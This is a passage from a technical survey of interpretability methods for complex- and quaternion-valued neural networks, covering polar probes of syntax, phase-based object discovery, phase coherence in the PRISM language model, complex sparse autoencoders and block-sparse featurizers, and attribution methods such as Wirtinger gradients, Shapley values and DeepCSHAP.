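Some of the most careful work with probes of this kind concerns real-valued language models. An earlier method, the structural probe, fits a linear map to make the squared distance between two words' activations match the number of grammatical links between them. The map is linear, but the squared distance is a quadratic function of the activations. It can indicate that two words are linked, but not how they are linked.

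Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, introduced a "polar probe" that uses direction as well as length. It subtracts one word's activations from the other's and applies a learned matrix B. As before, the length of the resulting vector should indicate whether the words are linked. Its direction should indicate the type of link, such as subject or object, and reversing it swaps the two words' roles. They trained B so that links of the same type point the same way and links of different types are at right angles.

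The measure of success was how often two links of the same type were more similar in direction than two links of different types, where chance is 50%. The polar probe scored 95%, the raw activations 80%, and the structural probe 74%. On a language model with random weights, the polar probe scored 50%. This is good evidence that the probe did not learn grammar by itself, although it doesn't rule out shortcuts that exist only in trained models.

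At least one such shortcut seems to matter, because Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found that both probes tend to link words simply because they are close together in the sentence. In simple sentences padded with adverbs, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. They also cite earlier evidence that probe performance does not carry over to "Jabberwocky" sentences, which use nonsense words in normal grammar.

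In a later experiment, *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) guarded against the effect of word distance. They gave models short descriptions of spatial layouts, family trees, metro maps and other structures, then added a list of the objects or people in a fixed order and probed the words in that list. In the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances peaked at about 0.80, and the correlation for relation types peaked at about 0.5 to 0.7. Both were near zero in a model with random weights. Adding the probe's directions to the activations also shifted the model's answers to questions about the structure, so these directions have some influence on its behavior.

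Family trees show a limit of the method. If "mother of" and "father of" are two fixed displacements, a father's mother and a mother's father would be at the same point, because adding the displacements in either order gives the same result. The "angles" in this work are between vectors in a real subspace, where about 32 dimensions captured most of the performance, and are not phases of individual units. The results do not show that language models use complex numbers.

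### Networks that store objects in phase

Direct evidence about phase comes from a line of image models built to use it. They were inspired by the neuroscience hypothesis that neurons representing parts of the same object fire in synchrony. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (Löwe, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) implements this idea with complex activations, in which magnitude represents the presence of a feature and phase encodes which object it belongs to.

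The complex autoencoder compresses and then reconstructs a small greyscale image. Each pixel's brightness becomes its magnitude, and every phase starts at zero. The network applies the same real weights to the real and imaginary parts, and each unit has a learned bias that can shift its phase. The training loss compares only the output magnitudes with the image, so it has no term for objects or phases.

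A gating step makes it useful for the network to separate objects by phase. Each layer averages the magnitude of the weighted sum of its inputs with the weighted sum of their magnitudes. With three inputs of magnitude 1 and weight 1, two at phase 0° and one at 180°, these values are 1 and 3. Their average is 2, the same as the two inputs at 0° would give alone. Features with opposite phases therefore do not interfere with each other. When Löwe and colleagues removed this step, object separation fell from perfect to almost chance.

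To read the phases, they place each pixel's phase on the unit circle and run k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with one cluster per object and one for the background. Pixels with small magnitudes have nearly random phases, so they first pull those pixels towards the centre of the circle. Rotating all the network's input phases rotates all its output phases equally, so only relative phase can carry meaning. Clustering suits this code because it compares pixels with one another. It also uses no labels, so it is less able than a trained probe to learn the task itself. K-means returns clusters whether or not the phases mean anything, so someone has to check the clusters against the true objects.

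Löwe and colleagues scored how well the phases separated the objects in an image, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The complex autoencoder scored 1.00 on images with two or three simple shapes, leaving out the background and the regions where objects overlap. It scored 0.97 on images with a handwritten digit and a shape, but only 0.67 with four shapes. They also clustered the phases inside the network and retrained the decoder to reconstruct an image from one cluster at a time. The decoder produced the individual objects, so the hidden layers had separated them too.

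Later models addressed some of these limits. *Contrastive Training of Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (2023) extended the method to colour images, though its models still performed worse than the best models that give each object a separate set of activations. *Rotating Features for Object Discovery* (Löwe, Lippe and colleagues, 2023) replaced each complex number with a higher-dimensional vector, because a circle has little room for many distinct phases. With six or more dimensions, the model separated all four shapes. It adds a separate bias in every dimension, so its behaviour depends on overall orientation, and absolute direction can carry information.

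In colour images, a clustering read-out can separate two objects by colour even if their phases are identical. A red object has small magnitudes in the blue channel, and a blue object has small magnitudes in the red channel, so setting small magnitudes to zero before clustering can distinguish them. Löwe and colleagues avoided this by averaging the directions across the channels that are active at each pixel. Colour can also influence the phases themselves. *Recurrent Complex-Weighted Autoencoders for Unsupervised Object Discovery* (Gopalakrishnan, Stanić and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier models relied on colour as a shortcut and had trouble separating objects of similar colours. A high clustering score on differently coloured objects may therefore mean that phase records colour.

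Their own model uses complex weights and modReLU, starts from random phases and feeds its output phases back in as input. The published scores come from clustering the phases of a hidden layer near the output, because these separated objects more clearly than the output phases, which would be the natural ones to cluster. Probing only the output would therefore have underestimated how well the model separates objects.

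Oscillator networks depart further from the original design. In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024), each unit is a vector of length 1, and connected units repeatedly pull one another towards alignment or opposition. After a number of steps, the resulting patterns differ only by a common rotation, so the network takes weighted sums of the vectors and keeps only the lengths. This builds a quadratic read-out of the kind described above into the architecture. Clustering the read-out features found objects in natural photographs better than several well-known real-valued models did, including DINO. Because the clustering did not use the raw directions, the result is weaker evidence about what they contain. *Kuramoto Attention* (2026) adds a similar synchronization step to a language model's attention layer, which makes phase and coherence explicit variables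 that can be recorded.

The newest model in this line, *OrthoRF* (Touska, Fagginger Auer and colleagues, 2026), removes the need for clustering. It trains rotating features so that each object takes its own axis, at right angles to the others, and a simple threshold on each coordinate then recovers the objects. Thresholding can also assign a pixel to two objects where they overlap, whereas k-means gives every pixel one label. On a measure of overlap between predicted and true objects, including their hidden parts, thresholding an intermediate layer scored about 0.98 with five axes, against about 0.80 for clustering the final output. However, the model trains more slowly and needs at least as many axes as objects. The result is encouraging for interpretability because ordinary tools can now read, coordinate by coordinate, a code that once needed a special read-out.

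### Phase and word meaning in PRISM

The ICML paper *Language as a Wave Phenomenon* (Yıldırım and Yücedağ, 2026) introduces PRISM, a complex-valued language architecture. PRISM represents each word or piece of a word as a vector of complex numbers and rotates each coordinate by an angle that depends on the word's position. Instead of using attention, each layer takes a Fourier transform along the sentence, multiplies each frequency by a learned complex number, and transforms back. Each frequency depends on the whole sentence, so this step lets words influence one another. Learned gates then scale the real and imaginary parts separately, so the layer can change phases depending on content. The activation function is modReLU.

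For their first measurements, they trained a version with a complex encoder and an ordinary real decoder to translate German into English. It scored 0.799 on COMET, a measure of translation quality, slightly below a real-valued Fourier model (0.805) and a standard Transformer (0.821). They then compared the trained vectors of 107 pairs of German words by "phase coherence". For words a and b, this is

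R = |Σ zₐz̄_b| / Σ |zₐ||z_b|,

with the sums running over the coordinates. R is 1 if the phase difference is the same in every coordinate, and near 0 if the differences point in all directions. It passes the rotation test, since rotating a coordinate affects both words equally. It also differs from cosine similarity. If one word's vector is the other's turned by 90° in every coordinate, R is 1 while the cosine similarity of the stacked real vectors is 0.

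| Word pairs | Mean R | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synonyms | 0.197 | 0.172 to 0.227 |
| Antonyms | 0.133 | 0.114 to 0.155 |
| Random pairs | 0.071 | 0.059 to 0.082 |

The differences between the groups are statistically significant, but even synonyms are far from coherent, and individual pairs vary a lot (the standard deviation among synonyms is 0.096). The average R for random pairs should be above zero, because even entirely random phases give an average of about 0.89/√d for d equally weighted coordinates, or 0.04 for 512 coordinates.

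Antonyms score above random pairs, which Yıldırım and Yücedağ take as a sign that coherence tracks relatedness rather than similarity of meaning. "Hot" and "cold" occur in nearly the same sentences, so training gives them similar vectors. Yıldırım and Yücedağ found similar behaviour in BERT, a real-valued language model. This makes their interpretation more plausible, but it also means the pattern is not specific to phase and might appear in any network that learns from the contexts of words.

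They also compared ambiguous words, like "bank", with unambiguous ones, using 146 words or word pieces in all. Ambiguous words turned further as they passed through the encoder, especially at layer 3, where a minority turned a great deal. The skewness of the angles was 1.59 for ambiguous words and 0.91 for the others.

The "phase rotation" measure is less specific than its name suggests. It is the ordinary angle between a layer's input and output, both treated as stacked real vectors. If a layer changes two complex coordinates from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the angle is about 27°, although neither phase has changed. The same angle can be computed in a real-valued Transformer, and ambiguous words might well turn further there too, since their context has to settle what they mean. The normalization in this version of PRISM can also make a magnitude negative, which flips the phase by 180°. This tends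 to happen to coordinates with below-average magnitudes, so some of the measured turning may reflect magnitude.

Neither measurement can show that PRISM uses phase to represent meaning or to resolve ambiguity. Coherence could be a by-product of training that later layers don't use, and ambiguous words may differ from unambiguous ones in other ways, such as frequency. Yıldırım and Yücedağ call these results observational and base their causal claims on separate experiments that alter the phases inside trained networks.

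## Sparse autoencoders for features with a phase

To train a probe, a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so researchers often use it to list what a network represents. Its encoder computes a coefficient, called a latent, for each direction in its dictionary, and nearly all latents are zero on any one input. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the latents. In the standard design, each latent is the output of a ReLU, so it is never negative.

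As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an SAE trained on the activations of a complex-valued or quaternion network. Arguments for or against using one rely on mathematics and on results from real-valued networks, some of which arrange concepts in circles.

### One feature, four latents

Suppose a complex layer represents a property, say the presence of a triangle, by the activation

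h = a·e^{iφ}·d,

where d is a fixed complex vector of length 1, a is how strongly the property is present, and the phase φ holds something else. In the object-discovery models, for example, φ would indicate which object the feature belongs to. After stacking the real and imaginary parts, d and id are two real vectors at right angles, and

h = (a cos φ)·d + (a sin φ)·id.

An ordinary SAE can reconstruct this feature exactly with four dictionary directions, d, −d, id and −id. It uses −d and −id because latents can't be negative, and at most two of the four are active at once. When a = 2 and φ = 30°, the latent for d is 1.73 and the latent for id is 1. When φ = 150°, the latent for id is still 1, but the latent for d is 0 and the latent for −d is 1.73.

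The reconstruction is perfect, but none of the four latents represents the presence of a triangle. Each is zero for half of all phases, so someone inspecting the latent for d would see it activate for some triangles and stay at zero for others, for no visible reason. The strength a is the square root of the sum of the four squared latents, but computing it requires knowing which four belong together.

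If all phases are equally common, the four directions are also arbitrary. Rotating them all by 45° within their plane leaves the error and the penalty unchanged, so two training runs on one network may return different latents. If the two sets differed by this rotation, each latent's best match in the other set would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, although both sets span the same plane.

Real language models show something similar. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examines latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Most are paired with a latent that points in the opposite direction and never fires at the same time. SAEs trained from different random seeds find the same subspace but different latents within it. A feature that takes every phase would produce both patterns, but opposite pairs alone could also come from a feature that varies along a single line.

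The four-latent solution has a cost, which is that two latents are usually active. Their sum is on average 27% larger than a, the value that a single well-aligned latent would need. An SAE can reduce this penalty by placing more directions around the circle, which researchers call tiling. In the extreme case, only one latent fires at a time. With k evenly spaced directions, the nearest one is up to 180°/k away from the activation, and the best multiple of it leaves a relative error of sin(π/k):

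| Directions on the circle | Worst relative error | Variance left unexplained, if phases are uniform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.71 | 18% |
| 8 | 0.38 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.3% |

Getting the worst error below 1% takes 315 directions. Researchers often judge an SAE by how much variance it explains. Eight directions explain 95%, which looks excellent even though they split one feature into eight.

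Quaternion features need more latents than complex ones. The directions d, id, jd and kd span four dimensions, so the exact solution has eight latents, with up to four active at once. If only one latent can be active, a regular arrangement of 24 directions has a worst-case error of 0.71, the same as four directions for a complex feature. Lowering that error to 0.38 takes a regular arrangement of 120 directions, compared with eight for a complex feature.

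Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, tested when SAEs tile a manifold, spreading their latents across it. For points from a circle of radius 1, SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents spread those latents around the circle, and the loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents grew. When the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues interpret these as one positive and one negative latent for each axis, which on a circle is the four-latent solution above.

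A likely reason is that a ReLU latent needs a threshold to respond to a narrow arc, and a given threshold produces the intended arc width at only one radius. A latent with a threshold of 0.71 fires within 45° of its direction at radius 1, within 69° at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5. If so, complex layers in which magnitude represents strength should mostly produce groups of four latents. Tiling is more likely in networks whose units have a fixed length, like the oscillator networks of Miyato and colleagues.

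Tiling could also leave too few latents for other features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common feature took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The researchers don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and they think the best argument against it is that features vary in strength.

### A complex SAE

The obvious remedy is to make the latents complex. With encoder vectors eₖ, dictionary vectors dₖ, thresholds θₖ and an offset b, a complex SAE would compute

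- cₖ = eₖᴴ(h − b)
- zₖ = ReLU(|cₖ| − θₖ) · cₖ/|cₖ|
- ĥ = b + Σ zₖdₖ

and minimize ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zₖ|. The second line is modReLU. The penalty, too, depends only on magnitude, so the phase can take any value at no cost. The triangle feature now needs a single latent. If a = 2, φ = 150° and the threshold is 0.1, the latent has magnitude 1.9 and phase 150°. The magnitude represents presence, and the phase represents whatever φ held.

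In real coordinates, the value of each complex latent gives a point in the plane spanned by d and id. The complex SAE is therefore a special case of the block-sparse featurizer, which *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced for real-valued vision models. A block-sparse featurizer groups its directions into blocks, turns each block on or off according to its norm, and leaves the position inside an active block free. One of its three versions shrinks each block with a function that is exactly modReLU for blocks of two.

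The complex SAE adds the constraint that the second direction in each block must be i times the first, which halves the number of parameters per block. A quaternion SAE would have blocks of four directions, with a quarter of the parameters of an unconstrained block. The directions would be d, id, jd and kd if the coefficient multiplies from the left, and d, di, dj and dk if it multiplies from the right.

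The tie can be wrong, for example when a feature turns one unit forwards and another backwards, giving activations e^{iφ} and e^{−iφ}. These activations lie in a real plane, so one untied block can represent them. A complex SAE needs two latents that always fire together, because multiplying by a complex number turns both units the same way. Replacing zd with zd + z̄d′ would fix this, but by the theorem on widely linear maps, that is an untied block in complex notation.

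One can check the tie by training untied blocks of two and computing the real dot product of v₂ with iv₁, where v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span a block. This product is 1 or −1 if the block is a complex latent, and 0 in the example just given. Choosing different axes inside the block can change only its sign.

In principle, both the ordinary and the complex SAE pass the rotation test for phase symmetry. If the encoder and dictionary rotate with the network's hidden units, the latents, error and penalty all stay the same. Rescaling the real and imaginary parts separately before training would break this symmetry, and Adam might disturb it. The two designs respond differently to a rotation inside the SAE. Rotating d by any angle and z by the opposite angle leaves their product unchanged. In a complex SAE, this shifts only the zero point of a latent's phase, so its magnitude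 and its change of phase between inputs stay the same. In an ordinary SAE, it replaces all four latents with different ones. Fel and colleagues argue more generally that a penalty should depend only on a block's length, because any rotated set of axes describes the same block. A complex SAE that penalized |Re z| + |Im z| would violate this rule.

In a CReLU network, the real and imaginary parts of a unit may represent unrelated things. A complex SAE could then merge two unrelated features, one along d and one along id, into a single latent whose phase reflects only their proportions. An ordinary SAE seems safer for these networks.

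### Complex and quaternion dictionaries before SAEs

Sparse coding, the older method from which SAEs descend, had a complex version long before anyone applied dictionaries to network activations. Młynarski (2013), in *Sparse, complex-valued representations of natural sounds*, writes a short stretch of sound as

x(t) ≈ Σ aᵢ(cos φᵢ · Aᵢ(t) + sin φᵢ · Bᵢ(t)),

with a penalty on the amplitudes aᵢ and none on the phases φᵢ. Because sound samples are real numbers, Aᵢ and Bᵢ are two free real vectors. Each pair is therefore an untied block of two.

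On small patches of natural images, this kind of model learns pairs of striped patterns with the same position, orientation and spacing, a quarter of a cycle apart. Shifting the image slightly changes the phase but not the amplitude, so the features are phase-invariant. Młynarski reports that only a small fraction of features learned from sound behave this way. In dictionaries trained on 50,000 speech snippets of 16 milliseconds, in 27 languages, the two vectors of a pair often had different frequencies. The ratios between their frequency peaks clustered near multiples of one half, which suggests that the pairs had captured harmonics of the voice. Rotating within the plane spanned by such a pair moves between harmonics. To get phase-invariant features, Młynarski had to add terms to the training objective that favoured a smoothly advancing phase and a slowly changing amplitude.

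An angle in a sparse code isn't a useful phase just because it is free to vary. The tied blocks in a complex SAE partly guard against this, since changing a latent's phase always rotates the network's units by the same angle. With untied blocks, researchers have to check what the angle means.

Quaternion dictionaries come from colour-image processing. *Low Rank Quaternion Matrix Completion Based on Quaternion QR Decomposition* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reason for using them, which is that they treat the three colour channels as a whole and so make better use of the coupling between channels. If a dictionary entry is a pattern p of real numbers, such as a vertical edge, multiplying it by the quaternion Ri + Gj + Bk gives the same edge in any colour. One active coefficient then replaces the three needed in a dictionary that handles red, green and blue separately, and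 its magnitude shows how strong the edge is.

Many of the methods needed to learn such dictionaries already exist. Common algorithms update a dictionary entry with a singular value decomposition, and *Full Quaternion Representation of Color images* (2020) describes a quaternion version, which factors any quaternion matrix into unitary quaternion matrices and real singular values. Xu, Yu and colleagues published a sparse quaternion representation of colour images in 2015, and *Quaternion Optimized Model with Sparse Regularization for Color Image Recovery* (2022) continues this work on damaged images. These methods all describe pixels, and it is an open question whether the hidden units of a quaternion network have the same structure.

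### Circles in language models

Real-valued language models provide the best evidence on how SAEs handle circular features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used ordinary SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They reasoned that the sparsity penalty would discourage an SAE from representing a circle with two latents, so it would use many latents pointing in similar directions. They therefore clustered the dictionary by cosine similarity and reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time. The days of the week and the months appeared as circles in calendar order in both models, as did the years of the 20th century in GPT-2.

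The circles also affect the model's answers. Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is". Engels and colleagues moved its activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle, set the rest of the activation to its average, and measured how far the answer shifted. The plane found through the SAE worked nearly as well as one fitted with labels (average scores of −2.01 and −2.58, where lower means a larger shift). When they applied the same planes two layers earlier, the SAE's plane still scored −2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect.

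Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how five SAE designs divide up such features in Llama 3.1 8B. In the ideal case, which they call "capture", a small fixed group of latents spans the whole feature. In "shattering", each latent covers its own region, and in "dilution", many overlapping latents jointly cover the feature. They found mostly dilution, with the reconstruction of a feature still improving well after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions the feature occupies. When the feature was the calendar year, some latents responded to the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others to the decade. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) explains such failures by arguing that each SAE design is built around a particular geometry and misses concepts that don't fit it, so no single design suits every network.

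Clustering by cosine similarity works only if the SAE has learned latents closely spaced around the whole circle. If it has learned only the directions d, −d, id and −id, their cosine similarities with one another are 0 or −1, so the method would put them in separate clusters. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents and found that cosine similarity failed, while two statistics based on which latents fire together worked.

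Grouping the latents that belong to one feature would be easier in a complex network. For two unit-length dictionary directions f and g, the magnitude of their Hermitian product, |fᴴg|, is 1 whenever one is a phase rotation of the other. This identifies all the latents of a feature, whether the SAE has tiled the circle with many latents or used only four. A researcher could therefore train an ordinary SAE on the stacked coordinates and group its latents afterwards, though nobody seems to have tried this.

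A circular arrangement does not imply a continuous phase. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the representation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports evidence against this in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and phrases unrelated to time, like "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted. In an early layer, small changes to the representation had little effect near each day and much larger effects between days, and weekdays in ordinary web text fell into seven clusters with almost nothing between them.

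This is fairly strong evidence that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. An SAE with one latent per day may therefore be the right description, and its apparent tiling may not be a defect. It is likewise worth plotting the phases of each latent in a complex SAE before treating them as continuous. If the phases fall into a few clusters, an ordinary SAE may describe the feature just as well.

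Many features may not be circular. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of many sizes on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features found with 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. They also prove that if activations are sparse, non-negative combinations of suitable directions, and enough different combinations occur, then no other equally efficient dictionary describes them exactly. Suitable directions can't include both d and −d, because the two can cancel, so the theorem doesn't cover the four-latent solution. It may still apply to features with a fixed phase in a complex network.

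### How well blocks work

Fel and colleagues tested block-sparse featurizers on artificial data made by adding up lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. Their three designs recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each component, compared with 53% for an ordinary SAE. They then trained the featurizers on activations from DINOv3, a large vision model. Blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had room for sixteen, and blocks of two to four dimensions described the activations in the fewest bits. Two-dimensional blocks are therefore close to the right size for this real-valued network, though many of its concepts need more than two dimensions.

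Their result on InceptionV1, an older image classifier, shows how a complex SAE could still split a feature across several latents. A single block covered all the curve orientations for which earlier work had found separate neurons and SAE latents. As a curve turned through a full circle, most of the block's output followed loops that went round once, twice and three times, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. If a complex network represented orientation θ in the same way, its activations would contain e^{iθ}, e^{2iθ} and e^{3iθ} along different directions, and a complex SAE would need three latents to represent one angle.

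A follow-up paper, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026), reported weaker results on test data containing 128 features, half of them curved, with four active at a time. The block-sparse featurizer recovered 77% of the variance, compared with 36% for an ordinary SAE and up to 65% for an SAE whose latents were grouped after training. When some features tended to occur together, the grouped SAE recovered at most 59%, while the block-sparse result did not change.

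Blocks still split some features, usually into two nearly perpendicular parts. Jerpelea and Ananthram don't fully understand why, but they raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90% with a rule that stops strongly overlapping blocks from firing on the same input. The tie in a complex SAE might also help, because a latent that has learned d already includes i·d, which leaves no perpendicular half of the circle for another latent to learn. Features with several harmonics could still split.

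Jerpelea and Ananthram also found the opposite problem, in which up to three unrelated linear features shared one block. They tried four times to fix this by mixing block sizes, but every attempt failed. For example, the usual selection rule selected large blocks too often, and correcting for size made it favor the smallest ones instead. A complex network may well contain both features with a varying phase and features with a fixed one, so its dictionary would ideally have both complex and real latents, but it is unclear how to train such a dictionary.

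Labels can help. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) used outlines of labelled objects to initialize and train blocks on DINOv3. They asked an OpenAI language model whether the image regions that activated a block most strongly had a specific meaning in common. Their blocks scored 93.4%, compared with 67.9% for blocks trained with the same object-based losses but without their initialization and adaptive weighting. The benefit partly carried over to categories without labels, where one block detected 66.1% of the images containing an object, compared with 59.2%, at about the same false alarm rate. Needing labels removes much of the appeal of an SAE, but the artificial images used to study phase already have them.

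### The missing experiment

The closest work to an SAE on a complex-valued network comes from physics. *Mechanistic Interpretability and Causal Feature Steering of Neural Quantum States* (Qi and Earls, 2026) studies Transformers that compute the wavefunction of a quantum system, which assigns a complex number to each arrangement of spins. Some of the SAE's latents correlated almost perfectly with physical quantities such as magnetization, and rescaling one of these latents smoothly changed the corresponding quantity. However, the network's internal activations are real. It outputs a probability and a phase as separate numbers and combines them into a complex number only at the end.

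A good first test would use the complex autoencoder of Löwe and colleagues, where phase is known to separate objects. One would record a hidden layer's activations on many images of two or three shapes, then train an ordinary SAE, a complex SAE and a featurizer with untied blocks of two on them. At equal parameter counts, the first two have the same number of latents, and the third has half as many blocks. Because a complex latent holds two numbers, a fair comparison would measure reconstruction error at an equal number of bits, as Fel and colleagues did.

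The complex SAE should perform best if the mathematics above describes the network well. The magnitude of one latent would then show whether a triangle is present, whatever its object's phase. The phase difference between two latents would take one value when their features belong to the same object and other values when they don't. The latents should also agree between random seeds, apart from the zero point of each latent's phase. If the untied blocks do better and the dot product of v₂ with iv₁ is far from 1 or −1, the tie is wrong.

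The ordinary SAE might also do just as well, because the phases of objects may settle near a few fixed values when every input phase is zero. Repeating the experiment with each image's input phases rotated by a random angle would test this. An ordinary SAE would then have to represent phases anywhere on the circle, while the magnitudes in a complex SAE could stay the same. The model of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, which starts from random phases, would be a useful second case.

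Neither model would show what happens in a network not designed to store objects in phase. One could test this with PRISM's modReLU encoder and an image classifier that uses CReLU. The complex SAE should lose most of its advantage on the CReLU classifier. Similarly, an ordinary SAE may do as well as one with blocks of four on quaternion networks that apply ReLU to each component.

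## Attributing an output to complex and quaternion inputs

Attribution methods divide an output among the inputs. The output is nearly always a real number, such as a class score, while each input is a complex number or a quaternion. An attribution method therefore has to combine the effects of each input's two or four real components into one share, and different ways of combining them give different results.

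### Gradients without a complex derivative

The simplest method is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when an input changes slightly. For a complex function, the ordinary derivative is the limit of (f(z + h) − f(z))/h as h shrinks to zero, and it exists only if that limit is the same for every direction of h. For f(z) = |z|² at z = 1, a small real step gives a ratio close to 2 and a small imaginary step gives a ratio close to 0, so f has no derivative there. Every useful class score has this problem, whatever activation function the network uses, because a real-valued function that is complex-differentiable everywhere must be constant.

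The Wirtinger derivatives avoid the problem by treating z = x + iy and its conjugate z̄ as separate variables:

- ∂f/∂z = ½(∂f/∂x − i ∂f/∂y)
- ∂f/∂z̄ = ½(∂f/∂x + i ∂f/∂y)

For z = x + iy, the Wirtinger derivatives ∂f/∂z and ∂f/∂z̄ exist whenever the derivatives of f with respect to x and y do. For |z|² = z·z̄, they are z̄ and z, which matches the product rule. If f is real, ∂f/∂z̄ points in the direction in which f increases fastest, and its length is half the rate of increase in that direction.

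Eilers and Jiang (2024), in *DeepCSHAP*, used ∂f/∂z̄ to adapt four gradient methods to complex networks. The first two are the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input. The third, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as an all-zero image, to the actual input. The fourth, guided backpropagation, sets negative gradients to zero at each layer during the backward pass. Complex gradients are not positive or negative, so Eilers and Jiang tried two versions of this method, modelled on zReLU and CReLU.

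All four methods give a complex number for each pixel, but a heatmap needs a real one. Eilers and Jiang tried taking the magnitude, which loses the sign, and adding the real and imaginary parts, which can cancel. A gradient of 1 − i, for example, scores 0. The sum also fails the rotation test. Rotating all the inputs by 45°, and compensating in the first layer's weights, turns a gradient of 1 into one whose parts add up to 1.41. With a rotation of 135°, they add up to 0. This matters in practice because the position of zero phase in radar and MRI data often depends on the instrument.

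The product 2z·∂f/∂z passes the test because rotating an input turns z and ∂f/∂z in opposite directions, and the two rotations cancel. Its real part is x ∂f/∂x + y ∂f/∂y, the ordinary gradient times input summed over the two coordinates, which measures how f changes as the input's magnitude is scaled. Its imaginary part, with the sign reversed, is the rate at which f changes as the input's phase turns. One backward pass therefore gives separate scores for magnitude and phase.

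### Two inputs that cancel

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a common alternative to gradients. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the inputs one at a time to the baseline.

For f = |z₁ + z₂|² with z₁ = 1, z₂ = −0.9 and a baseline of zero, the output is 1 with only the first input present, 0.81 with only the second, and 0.01 with both. Adding z₁ changes the output by 1 if it comes first and by 0.01 − 0.81 = −0.80 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.10. For z₂ the changes are 0.81 and −0.99, so its share is −0.09. The shares add up to 0.01, as they should.

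In general, the share of z₁ is |z₁|² + Re(z₁z̄₂), and the share of z₂ is |z₂|² + Re(z₁z̄₂). With the same magnitudes, 1 and 0.9, the shares depend on the phase difference as follows:

| Phase difference | Output | Share of z₁ | Share of z₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 3.61 | 1.90 | 1.71 |
| 90° | 1.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 180° | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.09 |

Integrated gradients gives exactly the same shares for this function, so the small values in the bottom row are not specific to Shapley values. They correctly add up to the output of 0.01, but a reader who took them as measures of importance would conclude that neither input matters much, even though removing z₁ raises the output to 0.81 and removing z₂ raises it to 1.

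Reporting three terms would be more informative: 1 for the first input alone, 0.81 for the second alone, and −1.8 for their interaction. The Shapley values hide the interaction by adding half of it to each input's value. But reporting every pair is impractical for a large input, since 512 inputs form 130,816 pairs.

The gradient with respect to phase can similarly fail to show an input's influence. When the phases are opposite, the output is at its minimum, so the gradient is zero and turning either input slightly barely changes the output. Yet turning z₂ by 180° would raise the output from 0.01 to 3.61.

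Real inputs with opposite signs can also cancel, and this example uses real numbers. In a complex layer, though, inputs can cancel to any degree, depending on their phases. A small share is therefore weak evidence that an input is unimportant, and removing the input is a worthwhile check.

### How DeepCSHAP works

Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of the inputs, which is impossible for an image. DeepSHAP, a widely used method for real-valued networks, approximates them layer by layer. It computes each input's contribution φ to a single layer and divides it by the difference between the input and its baseline. The resulting multipliers combine across layers in the same way as derivatives. In a complex-valued network, for small differences, this ratio depends on the direction in which the input differs from the baseline, which is the same defect the ordinary derivative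 has.

DeepCSHAP, the complex version by Eilers and Jiang, handles the real and imaginary parts separately. For an input that differs from its baseline by Δ, the steps are:

1. Split the contribution in two. The real partial contribution φ_R is the effect of adding the real part while the imaginary part is still at its baseline. The imaginary partial contribution φ_I is the effect of then adding the imaginary part. Both are averages over subsets of the other inputs.
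2. Compute the partial multipliers m_R = φ_R/Re(Δ) and m_I = φ_I/Im(Δ). If a denominator is below 10⁻⁶, use a derivative in place of the ratio.
3. Combine them as in the Wirtinger derivatives, into m = ½(m_R − i m_I) and m′ = ½(m_R + i m_I).
4. Pass the multipliers back through the layers. If layer g feeds into f, and h is the two together, then m(h) = Σ [m(gⱼ)·mⱼ(f) + m(ḡⱼ)·m′ⱼ(f)], with a sum over the outputs gⱼ of the first layer. The formula for m′(h) has m′(gⱼ) and m′(ḡⱼ) in place of m(gⱼ) and m(ḡⱼ).
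5. Recover the input's total contribution as (m + m′)Re(Δ) + i(m − m′)Im(Δ).

In step 4, m(ḡⱼ) is the multiplier for the conjugate of gⱼ. The published formula has a bar over the whole multiplier, and reading this as the conjugate of m(gⱼ) gives wrong answers. For example, if g(y) = iy and f(x) = Re x, that reading gives the input i a contribution of 0, although the output is −1.

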